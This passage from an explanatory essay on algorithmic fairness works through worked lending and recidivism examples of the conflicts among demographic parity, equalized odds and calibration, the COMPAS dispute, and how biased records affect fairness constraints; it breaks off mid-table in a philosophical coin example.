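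To reach demographic parity at a screening rate of 75%, doctors would need to raise the risk threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would get a test that isn't worth the trouble. Replacing demographic parity with equal false positive rates would also require different thresholds and cause the same kinds of harm.

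In criminal justice, the two criteria can require almost the same thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel use data from Broward County, where the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They suppose that judges should detain anyone with a risk above 25%. The best way to equalize false positive rates is to use thresholds of 17% and 31%, and demographic parity requires 16% and 31%. (The paper assigns the lower threshold to black defendants, but its own explanation, that white defendants would face too strict a standard, implies the reverse.)

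Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that when risks vary continuously, for almost every combination of risk distributions, no policy that maximises overall benefit satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. The theorem does not cover a perfect predictor, which gives everyone a risk of 0 or 1. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that such a predictor would have equal false positive rates. Better information can therefore eventually eliminate a gap in error rates, but not a gap in selection rates.

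Corbett-Davies and Goel question the incentives that Hardt and colleagues hope for, because better predictions may not steadily bring groups' error rates closer together. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. In Broward County, this was slightly higher for black defendants (76%) than for white defendants (75%), but black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the predictions for black defendants worse by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the measure for black defendants had fallen to 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

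This is a strong objection to equalizing false positive rates alone. It has less force against equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. Worse predictions leave more actual reoffenders below the threshold, so if one group's scores were barely better than chance, the true positive rates would probably differ a great deal and the rule would fail that requirement.

A false positive rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging people, most of them black, with minor drug offences, and that judges release all the new defendants before trial because their risk of violence is low. Suppose judges had been detaining 300 of the 1,000 black defendants who would not reoffend. If 500 more black people who would not reoffend are arrested and released, the false positive rate for black defendants falls from 30%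 to 20%, although the same 300 people are still in jail.

One reply to this argument is that it depends on agreement about benefits and burdens. In diabetes screening, the patient receives the benefit and bears most of the burden, so a threshold that is best for each patient is a natural standard, whereas a lender's threshold serves the lender. An applicant who would repay gains nothing from being refused under the same rule as everyone else, and she may reasonably object that applicants who would repay are refused more often in her group than in others. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves allow that different thresholds for different groups may be justified when decisions have wider effects, such as changing the long-run distribution of wealth.

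Corbett-Davies and colleagues doubt, though, that a formal criterion is the right way to pursue such aims. They simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, which wanted both strong students and more students from a disadvantaged group. They tested five criteria based on cause and effect, including a version of equalized odds based on whether each applicant would graduate if admitted. For every policy that satisfied one of these criteria, some other policy would have admitted a stronger class with more students from the disadvantaged group. A college with these aims would do better to decide how much academic strength it will give up to admit more disadvantaged students, and then admit the best applicants from each group.

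## Can demographic parity hold together with the other criteria?

When base rates differ, no useful predictor satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, and no score satisfies both demographic parity and calibration within groups. Even without demographic parity, calibration and equalized odds still conflict with each other unless the predictor is perfect.

Conflicts like these are older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, Darlington, Thorndike, Cole and others proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that they could not all hold at once. *The Pokémon Theorem*, by Daniel and Alex Smola, recounts this history and derives the modern results from the single fact that a group's overall rate is an average of the rates among its positives and its negatives, weighted by the base rate.

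### Demographic parity and equalized odds

For the lender, this fact is the familiar equation

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Under equalized odds, only the base rate on the right can differ between the groups. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's leaves

gap in selection rates = base-rate gap × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

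If the base rates differ, the groups' selection rates are equal only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The lender then approves people who would default as often as people who would repay, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. Bargh and colleagues prove this result and call such a predictor a random classifier, though a lender that approved everyone would also meet this condition.

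Suppose the lender's predictor is right equally often about people who would repay and people who would default, in both groups. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the selection rates are:

| Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
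| 70% | 70% | 30% | 54% | 42% | 12 points |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 58% | 34% | 24 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

Every 10-point increase in accuracy widens the gap in approval rates between the groups by 6 points. A lender that improves its predictor while maintaining equalized odds therefore moves further from demographic parity.

Bargh and colleagues also show the conflict on the axes of an ROC curve. All the pairs of true and false positive rates that give a group a selection rate of 45% lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The lines for groups A and B cross only where both rates are 45%, a point on the diagonal, where decisions are no better than random selection.

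Demographic parity can hold together with one of the two conditions of equalized odds, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates. When the lender with a perfect predictor approved 60% of both groups, it also satisfied equal opportunity, but its false positive rates differed by 42.9 points. In the invented mortgage example, Bargh and colleagues give a rule that passes 35% of both experienced and young workers, with a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, but its true positive rates are 45% for experienced workers and 80% for young workers. In each case, because one rate is equal across groups, the difference in base rates has to show up entirely in the other.

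The conflict also depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose borrowers can repay on time, repay late or default. In each group, 20% would default, and the groups differ only in how many of the rest would repay late. A lender that identified defaulters perfectly and approved everyone else would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

### The cost of requiring both

A small gap in selection rates is possible under equalized odds, but the errors are numerous. *The Pokémon Theorem* gives a lower bound for any rule with equal true and false positive rates:

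overall error rate ≥ m × (1 − gap in selection rates ÷ base-rate gap)

Here m is the smaller of the overall base rate and one minus that rate. With equal numbers of applicants in both groups, the lender's overall base rate is 45%, so m is 0.45.

| Gap in selection rates | Minimum error rate without equalized odds | Minimum error rate with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15% | 45% |
| 10 points | 10% | 30% |
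| 20 points | 5% | 15% |
| 30 points | 0% | 0% |

A lender with a perfect predictor could reach a 10-point gap under equalized odds by giving loans by lottery to a third of the creditworthy applicants in each group. It would approve 200 people in group A and 100 in group B, and refuse 600 people who would have repaid. Without equalized odds, 200 errors were enough to reach the same gap because each error narrowed it, but the two groups then had different error rates.

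Most real rules satisfy neither criterion, and a more general form of the equation covers them:

gap in selection rates = A's base rate × gap in true positive rates + (1 − A's base rate) × gap in false positive rates + base-rate gap × (B's true positive rate − B's false positive rate)

Under the 50% rule, the lender with four score bands had a 37.5-point gap in selection rates. Unequal true positive rates account for 14.3 points of it, unequal false positive rates for 6.1, and the last term for 17.1. The lender's best rule under equalized odds removes the first two terms and leaves a gap of 18.6 points. To reach demographic parity, the lender has to make the first two terms negative enough to cancel the third, which means giving group B the higher true and false positive rates. This is why creditworthy applicants in group B were more likely to get a loan when the lender approved 45% of both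 groups.

Smola and Smola describe the difference between groups as an "unfairness budget" that a designer has to allocate somewhere. They also extend the result to fair representations, the re-encoded data that Zhao and Gordon studied. If base rates differ and the encoded data satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, the data contain no information about the outcome. Smola and Smola tested three kinds of method for learning such representations on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most of the resulting predictors were much less informative than the limit for their remaining unfairness. Randomized thresholds for each group came much closer to that limit.

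### Demographic parity and calibration

Adding up the scores shows that demographic parity conflicts with calibration within groups. In group A, 525 people score 0.9, so their scores add up to 472.5. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of these people would repay, which is also 472.5 people on average. The same is true in every band, so the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would repay. Each group's average score therefore equals its base rate, which is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

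For a score, demographic parity requires the same distribution in both groups, and hence the same average. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) treat the weaker requirement of equal averages as a version of demographic parity. When base rates differ, no calibrated score can meet even this weaker requirement, including one that predicts perfectly. Replacing calibration with sufficiency doesn't help, because if each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups, the lender can relabel it with that rate and obtain a calibrated score.

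This result is about scores. A lender can keep its calibrated scores and still make decisions that satisfy demographic parity, as the four-band lender did by using a different threshold for each group. But approval then no longer implied the same chance of repayment in both groups. At a selection rate of 45%, 90% of approved borrowers in group A would repay, compared with 54% in group B.

Equal precision alone is compatible with demographic parity. When the lender with a perfect predictor approved 30% of both groups, all the borrowers in both groups repaid. But the refused applicants would have repaid at different rates, 300 of 700 in group A and none in group B.

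### Calibration and equalized odds

Kleinberg and colleagues adapt equalized odds to scores by comparing averages. People who would repay must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who would default. Call these averages y and x. A calibrated score averages to the base rate b, so in each group

b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

which rearranges to

x = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − y)

For group A this gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y), and for group B it gives x = 0.43 × (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, so the score must predict perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear.

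The four-band lender's scores are calibrated and the two groups have different base rates, so the average scores for people who would repay and for people who would default cannot both match across groups. People who would repay average 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, while people who would default average 0.3 in group A and 0.17 in group B.

Tolerating small differences helps only a little. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can nearly satisfy all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* gives a simpler limit for calibrated scores. The average distance between a person's score and their outcome (0 or 1) can't exceed the largest difference between the groups' averages divided by the base-rate gap. If the lender tolerated differences of 3 points, its scores would have to be within 10 points of the outcome on average,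 but they are 24 points away.

The result holds however the scores are calculated, even if people estimate the probabilities themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true: its estimates are skewed for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. The researchers do not recommend which condition to give up.

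Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for yes-or-no predictions, with equal precision in place of calibration. For every repaid loan, the lender makes (1 − precision) ÷ precision loans that default. Writing both kinds of loan as shares of the group gives

false positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

If both groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, each group's false positive rate is proportional to b ÷ (1 − b). For the lender, the false positive rate is then 3.5 times as high in group A as in group B. An imperfect rule can avoid this conflict if it makes no false positives. The lottery that gave loans to a third of the creditworthy applicants did this, with 100% precision in both groups.

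### The COMPAS dispute

The modern theorems grew out of an argument about the COMPAS score, where a positive prediction labels a defendant as higher risk. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) examined the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County for the news organisation ProPublica. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 59% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants reoffended, so precision was similar for the two groups.

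COMPAS made very different errors for black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued that the score was equally predictive for both groups. CJI, a criminal justice institute, reports that Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica replied to Northpointe, repeating that precision was about 60% for both groups but that the errors fell unequally. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but not on which ones measured fairness.

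Chouldechova showed why both sets of numbers could be right. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. She found that precision was approximately equal at every cutoff of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, while error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs.

Chouldechova's equation also shows roughly how much inequality the different base rates make unavoidable. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The observed ratio was 1.9, and the true positive rates were also unequal, at 72% for black defendants and 52% for white defendants. The theorem therefore shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, but not that the observed imbalance was. Among defendants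 who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

Such differences matter if courts punish people according to their score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum were a year in jail and the minimum were no jail, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

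Correcting one inequality can cause many other errors. To give black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping precision the same, the score would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ by using a different cutoff for each group.

Neither side asked for demographic parity, which Chouldechova thinks suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify in predicting reoffending. Equalized odds would have brought COMPAS close to demographic parity anyway. Based on the figures above, the score labelled about 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk, a gap of 24 points. If both groups had the white defendants' error rates, the gap would be about 3.5 points (the 12-point base-rate gap times 0.29). The two criteria conflict only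 mildly here because the base-rate gap is modest and the score is not very accurate. Equal precision is much harder to combine with either of them.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the precision figures, on which Northpointe's defence relied. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

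### Can a longer list of criteria certify fairness?

The main theorem in *The Pokémon Theorem* is that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. So if no single criterion is enough, a regulator can't certify fairness by drawing up a longer list.

Each criterion in the theorem compares the groups' averages of some quantity calculated from people's features, such as income or whether the lender approves them. Any finite list of such criteria can miss a difference between the groups. Suppose a regulator has ten criteria. Together with the requirement that a group's shares add up to 100%, they impose eleven equations. If the population contains twelve kinds of people, it is always possible to change their proportions in one group and still satisfy all eleven equations. The groups then pass every test but still differ. An eleventh criterion would detect this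 difference, but the same argument shows that the longer list can also miss one if there are thirteen kinds of people.

The theorem rules out a finite proof that two groups have identically distributed data. Identical distribution is a very demanding idea of fairness. Two groups could fail it because their average shoe sizes differ, which has no bearing on a loan. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. A difference like shoe size is therefore not evidence that a lender treats anyone unfairly.

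The claim that a finite checklist "certifies nothing" is also too strong. A lender that passes a test of equal selection rates has equal selection rates, which may be all that a policy requires. A finite list can be complete when the data take only a few values. With four score bands, equal selection rates at three thresholds prove that the two groups have the same distribution of scores. The theorem also leaves out criteria based on cause and effect and the requirement to treat similar people similarly.

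In practice, a short list of criteria can detect much of the difference between groups. Smola and Smola found that equalizing the best possible criteria reduced a standard measure of this difference to 10% of its original value with 12 criteria on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the Californian income data. These criteria were mathematical combinations of features chosen for each dataset, so a regulator's list of familiar criteria might do worse. The theorem means that passing a checklist does not prove fairness, but checking is still useful.

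### Checking base rates first

Bargh and colleagues apply the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds to Dutch practice. They note that the framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights does not explicitly mention error rates. A profiling system could pass the framework's comparison of selection rates while selecting innocent people in one group far more often than in another. It could also fail even though its error rates were equal across groups.

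Bargh and colleagues, who work for a justice ministry but do not write on its behalf, advise auditors to examine base rates before relying on demographic parity. If base rates differ, an organisation that needs both demographic parity and equalized odds can only select people at random, unless society can remove the causes of the difference.

The advice is sound but hard to follow, since auditors often use demographic parity because they don't know the outcomes. A rough estimate of the base rates can still be useful, because under equalized odds the gap in selection rates can never exceed the gap in base rates. An auditor who knew only that the lender's base rates were 60% and 30% could tell that its error rates were unequal under the 50% rule, where selection rates were 37.5 points apart. With a gap of 30 points or less, the auditor couldn't tell whether the error rates were equal. The lender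 in the first example had selection rates 28 points apart, and it still refused creditworthy applicants in group B more often than in group A.

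## What changes if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased?

So far, an error has meant a mismatch between a prediction and the recorded label. If the labels are wrong, demographic parity can raise true accuracy while lowering accuracy measured against those labels. Whether it does depends on how the labels are wrong.

### How records go wrong

Records can mislabel people. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give the example of a program that learns to score CVs from a prejudiced hiring manager's past scores. In those scores, the manager rated some strong candidates from the disadvantaged group as weak.

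Records can also leave people out. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority used a model to choose whom to check, and the model rated people of non-Dutch nationality as higher risks. Its data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report a foreigner than a Dutch person who had done the same thing. Data collected this way would exaggerate the difference between the groups even if every recorded case were real fraud, because many Dutch offenders would be missing.

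A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A judge wants to know who will commit another crime, but the data show who was arrested again. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2021) cites evidence that the police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the best-known documented case, an algorithm widely used in American health care to assign patients a level of risk. As Favier and colleagues recount, it used health costs as a proxy for health needs, although the health system had historically spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than white patients with the same risk level. Even if the cost figures were accurate and a model predicted them perfectly, it would still have understated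 black patients' needs.

### The lender with biased records

The imaginary lender's records show that 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B would repay. Suppose 600 people in each group would actually repay, but the records wrongly list half of those in group B as defaulters. The true base rates are then equal, and the whole 30-point gap comes from errors in the records.

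A predictor that matches the records perfectly approves 600 people in group A and 300 in group B. Its measured accuracy is 100%, but its true accuracy is 85% because it rejects 300 people in group B who would repay.

Suppose the lender now approves 600 people in each group. According to the records, this adds 300 errors. If the extra 300 people are the mislabelled ones, approving them removes every true error. But if the lender draws them at random from the 700 recorded defaulters, about 129 would repay and 171 would default. The lender would also still refuse about 171 people who would repay, making about 343 true errors in total, up from 300. Extra approvals reduce true errors only if more than half of the extra people approved would repay.

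The common selection rate matters too. Measured against the records, every common rate from 30% to 60% produces 300 errors. If the lender selects only people who would repay, the true number of errors is 0 at 60%, 300 at 45% and 600 at 30%. A commercial lender that loses more on a default than on a refusal has a reason to choose 30%, which satisfies demographic parity but doubles the true errors. Parity corrects for the bias in the records only if the lender raises group B's selection rate instead of lowering group A's.

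### Can the lender find the right people?

If the mislabelling is random among group B's repayers, the mislabelled repayers look just like the others, and a model trained on the lender's data still ranks applicants in the right order. Suppose group B has the same true scores as group A in the four-band example: 525 people at 0.9, 100 at 0.6, 100 at 0.4 and 275 at 0.1. Since the records mislabel half of the repayers in every band, the model gives these bands scores of 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05.

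All four scores are below 50%, so the 50% rule approves nobody in group B. The most accurate rule under demographic parity, again judged by the records, approves the top band in both groups. Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting the data. The lender would give each recorded repayer in group B a weight of 3.5, so that the ratio of repayers to defaulters matches group A's, and then apply the 50% rule.

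| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Errors according to the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% rule | 625 | 0 | 460 | 760 |
| Demographic parity | 525 | 525 | 533 | 360 |
| Reweighting | 625 | 625 | 553 | 320 |

Demographic parity cuts the true errors by more than half, and reweighting reduces them to the minimum possible with these scores. But the three rules rank in reverse order when errors are counted against the records, so a lender that tested them on its own data would choose the one with the most true errors.

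The ranking can fail if the recording errors follow a pattern. Suppose all the mislabelled people used one branch, where a clerk entered late payments as defaults. The model would predict that this branch's customers default and rank them at the bottom of group B. To meet demographic parity, the lender would then approve other members of group B rather than the people who were mislabelled.

Health costs may have the same problem. If cost understates need most for patients who struggle to get any care, the sickest black patients won't have the highest costs, and selecting more black patients by predicted cost will miss them. Favier and colleagues argue more generally that a correction has to change the labels of the right patients, or it can move the model further from the truth. A hospital that can measure health directly would do better to predict health instead of cost.

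### Two worldviews

A decision-maker usually can't tell which of these situations it is in. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives a framework for stating what the decision-maker assumes. The "construct space" contains the qualities it would like to base a decision on, such as an applicant's potential or perseverance. The "observed space" contains what it can measure, such as school grades or answers to a survey about perseverance. Nobody observes the construct space, so any claim that a decision is fair depends on an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

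One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that people differ in reality about as much as they differ in the data. A college that adopts it believes that some combination of grades and test scores correctly compares applicants' true abilities.

The opposing worldview is that the data are structurally biased, meaning that measurement distorts differences between groups more than differences within them. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. Random noise that affects everyone alike isn't structural bias. People who hold this worldview commonly also assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, even if individuals differ widely.

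Yeom and Tschantz argue that each worldview supports a different fairness criterion. They start from the principle, which both sides could accept, that a rule should not amplify disparity. A rule amplifies disparity if its gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in true outcomes. They say that a worldview motivates a criterion if two conditions hold whenever the worldview is correct. Any rule that satisfies the criterion must not amplify disparity, and a perfect predictor of the true outcome must satisfy the criterion.

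If both groups have the same rate of true outcomes, even though their recorded rates differ, then any gap in selection rates amplifies disparity. A perfect predictor of the true outcomes would select both groups at the same rate, so this worldview motivates demographic parity.

If the recorded outcomes are accurate, there are two reasons to use equalized odds. A perfect predictor satisfies it, even though that predictor may select groups at different rates. Equalized odds also keeps the gap in selection rates from exceeding the gap in base rates, so predictions don't amplify the existing disparity.

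Equalized odds loses this guarantee if the records are biased. The lender whose predictor perfectly matches its records satisfies equalized odds on those records, but its selection rates differ by 30 points between the groups even though the true gap is zero.

The argument explains how two people who agree about what discrimination is can still choose different criteria because they disagree about the data. It is weaker as a defence of either criterion, since avoiding amplification is a modest requirement. Yeom and Tschantz describe a rule that selects half of each group but is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other. This rule satisfies demographic parity without amplifying any disparity. They recommend using such tests to start an investigation and offer no algorithm for enforcing them.

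### What fairness constraints can recover

Blum and Stangl ask when a fairness constraint would help a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy. In their model, the two groups have equal true base rates and group A's data are sound. The best possible rule selects the same share of each group and has the same probability η, below one half, of being wrong about any person.

In group B's biased data, some actual positives are missing, some actual negatives may be missing too, and some of the remaining positives are labeled negative. These omissions and labeling errors occur at random among people with the same true outcome, regardless of their other features.

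Ordinary training can then go badly wrong. Suppose η is one third and two-thirds of group B's positives are missing from the data. Among the people in group B whom the best rule would select, positives outnumbered negatives by two to one before the loss. Negatives now outnumber positives by three to two, so the rule that makes the fewest errors on the remaining data rejects the whole group.

Their main theorem is that equal opportunity can prevent this. Among all rules with equal true positive rates on the biased data, the one with the fewest recorded errors is the best rule for the true data, as long as two inequalities hold. The inequality that prevents the program from rejecting everyone is

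(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × β₊ × (1 − 2ν) − η × β₋] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, β₊ and β₋ are the shares of its positives and negatives that remain in the data, and ν is the share of the remaining positives that have the wrong label. The first term measures the recorded errors the program avoids by selecting the promising people in group A. The second does the same for group B and can be negative. Equal opportunity stops the program from selecting the promising people in one group and rejecting those in the other, so group A's sound data can outweigh group B's biased data. The other inequality similarly prevents the program from selecting everyone.

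The theorem applies even when the bias is severe. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold no matter how many people are missing or mislabelled, as long as it is not all of them.

If the groups are equal in size, half of group B's repayers are mislabelled and nobody is missing from the data, the conditions reduce to η < 1/3. This explains the remaining errors under demographic parity in the four-band example, where equal opportunity leads to the same rule. The rule correctly approves people who score 0.9, whose 10% chance of defaulting is below one third. It wrongly refuses those who score 0.6, because their chance is 40%. Blum and Stangl's model doesn't mix such cases, because its best rule has the same chance of being wrong about everyone.

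Equalized odds also recovers the best rule when people are missing from the data, but not when their outcomes are mislabelled. If the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, it would violate equalized odds, because its recorded false positive rate would be 0% in group A and 42.9% in group B. Group B's rate would be that high because 300 of its 700 recorded defaulters would in fact repay.

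### Does demographic parity recover the best rule?

Blum and Stangl answer that requiring demographic parity on biased data does not recover the best rule, but their example concerns missing people rather than wrongly recorded outcomes. Half of each group is positive, the features reveal who is positive, and half of group B's positives are missing from the data. The best rule therefore selects half of group A in the data but only a third of group B, which violates demographic parity there.

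Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, so the best rule still selects equal shares of both groups. The claim that parity has similar limitations with mislabelled people is therefore too sweeping. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule in this model. If the features reveal the true outcome and mislabelling is the only problem, these conditions reduce to r × ν < 1/2, which always holds when group B is a minority.

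Their theorem also covers people missing from the data, but the proof appears to use selection rates from the full population. Blum and Stangl use selection rates from the biased data, which is why the conclusions differ.

Sharma and Deshpande also extend the equal-opportunity theorem. It still holds if the best rule's chance of error varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a set maximum. It also holds for any distribution of scores if the rule may decline to decide uncertain cases and satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, but the guarantee then covers only those cases. In the four-band example, someone else would have to decide about people who score 0.6 and 0.4, and the constrained rule would treat the other bands correctly.

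They also study bias that recurs each time an organisation collects data, and derive limits on how many rounds of this bias equal opportunity can withstand. They warn that these simple models can't faithfully represent historical and social biases, which result from complex interactions over time.

### When parity overshoots

The lender could also have the same records because some people are missing from them. Suppose 1,750 people in group B applied and 1,050 of them would repay, but 750 of those repayers never entered the data. The records would then contain 300 repayers and 700 defaulters, the same counts as before, and every label would be correct.

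A perfect predictor would approve 30% of the group B applicants in the data and 60% of all 1,750 who applied. If the lender changes the predictor to approve 60% of those in the data, it will also approve 300 people who default. It would then approve 1,350 of the 1,750, or 77%. Group A's rate is still 60%, so enforcing parity on the data creates a 17-point gap among all applicants.

Favier and colleagues prove that when selection bias has harmed only one of two groups, even the correct model selects the groups at different rates on the biased data, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. A method that equalizes the rates on that data must therefore move away from the correct model.

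They use this result to explain simulations by Wick and colleagues, who created data with equal base rates and then corrupted them. When the labels were wrong, penalising the gap in selection rates brought a model closer to the fair one. When people were missing from the data, the penalised model overcorrected. One version avoided this by measuring the gap on a separate, unbiased set of people, which didn't require knowing their outcomes. A lender could do the same by comparing selection rates among everyone who applies, instead of among the people in its training data.

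### Could the gap be an artefact?

Favier and colleagues give a test of whether random mislabelling could have turned equal base rates into the recorded ones. For each group, the data put limits on the true base rate:

- It is at most the recorded base rate divided by the highest recorded probability of a positive outcome for any kind of person in the group.
- It is at least one minus the recorded share of negatives divided by the highest recorded probability of a negative outcome.

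To find the upper limit on the true base rate, suppose some people in group B have a recorded repayment probability of 0.9. If the records mislabelled more than 10% of repayers at random, nobody's recorded probability could be that high. At least 90% of repayers must therefore be labelled correctly, so if the recorded base rate is 30%, the true rate is at most 30% ÷ 0.9, or about 33%. The same reasoning, applied to non-repayers wrongly recorded as repayers, gives the lower limit.

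If the groups' ranges overlap, their true base rates could be equal. In the four-band example, group A's range is 56% to 67%. When group B's scores are 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, its range is 26% to 67%, so mislabelling could explain the whole gap. With group B's original scores, which run from 0.9 to 0.1, its range is only 22% to 33%, so random mislabelling can't explain the gap.

Passing the test shows only that equal base rates are possible. The data can fail it even when the gap isn't real, because mislabelling may depend on the features. For example, if the lender can predict its records perfectly, the ranges shrink to exactly 60% and 30%, and the data fail the test even if half of group B's repayers are mislabelled. The limits of these ranges depend on the most extreme probabilities in each group, which are hard to estimate from a small sample.

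The test can never rule out that people are missing from the data. Favier and colleagues prove that any recorded gap could have come from equal base rates if certain people were left out.

Better evidence has to come from outside the records. The lender could investigate a random sample of 100 of the 700 recorded defaulters in group B. If half of group B's repayers are mislabelled, about 43 of the 100 will have repaid, and if the records are correct, none will. The lender would have to check group A as well, since group A's records may also contain mistakes. To find applicants missing from its records, it would need another list to compare them with.

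When the problem is the choice of target, investigators can compare the target with a more direct measure. In the health-care case, they compared how sick black and white patients were at the same risk level. Blum and Stangl cite studies in which groups committed certain offences at similar rates but the police arrested them at very different rates. This is good evidence that arrest records exaggerate the gap for those offences, but it doesn't show that the groups commit other offences at equal rates.

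Randomised experiments have found that people give lower scores to CVs from a disadvantaged group. Such findings show that the labels are biased, but not how much of a recorded gap the bias explains, because there may also be a real difference between the groups.

### If the gap is real, or partly real

If someone imposes demographic parity because they wrongly believe the groups are equal, it again reduces accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz prove that Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error then applies to the true outcomes. A real gap may itself result from injustice, and equal selection rates may then be morally justified, but they don't make the predictions more accurate.

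Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be exactly true in practice. They propose a hybrid in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. Their test for this hybrid permits selection rates to differ by up to α times the recorded gap, so setting α to 0 gives demographic parity. The rule has to make errors if α is too low and may amplify disparity if it is too high.

Suppose 450 people in group B would repay but the records list only 300 of them, so half of the recorded 30-point gap is real. A lender that follows the records refuses 150 people who would repay, while one that approves 600 people in each group lends to at least 150 who would default. Either way, the lender makes at least 150 errors among 2,000 applicants. If more than half of the gap comes from biased records, approving 600 in each group can be more accurate, provided the lender can identify the mislabelled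 people. Following the records is more accurate if bias accounts for less than half of the gap.

The lender can choose a target between the two extremes. If it investigated 100 of the 700 recorded defaulters and found that 21 had repaid, it could estimate that about 150 of the 700 were mislabelled and aim to approve 450 people in group B.

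## When is demographic parity morally justified despite its cost?

If the lender's records are right, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, demographic parity makes the lender's decisions less accurate. Defending it then requires a reason other than accuracy. Its defenders mostly appeal to the injustice that caused the gap in repayment rates, or to the effects of the decisions on later applicants.

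Many researchers doubt that demographic parity can be defended in general. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable*, quote a blog post in which Hardt calls any paper that adopts demographic parity as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". Hardt allows that demographic parity is reasonable for some applications, but thinks the case for it is subtle.

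### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) gives the best-known philosophical argument that fairness does not require demographic parity. Hedden invents a fair prediction rule that violates parity, and one such rule is enough to refute the claim that every fair rule must satisfy it.

Everyone in a population gets a weighted coin at random and then goes, also at random, to room A or room B. Each coin has a label that gives its chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, and Hedden's rule predicts heads whenever the number on the label is above one half. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

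| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
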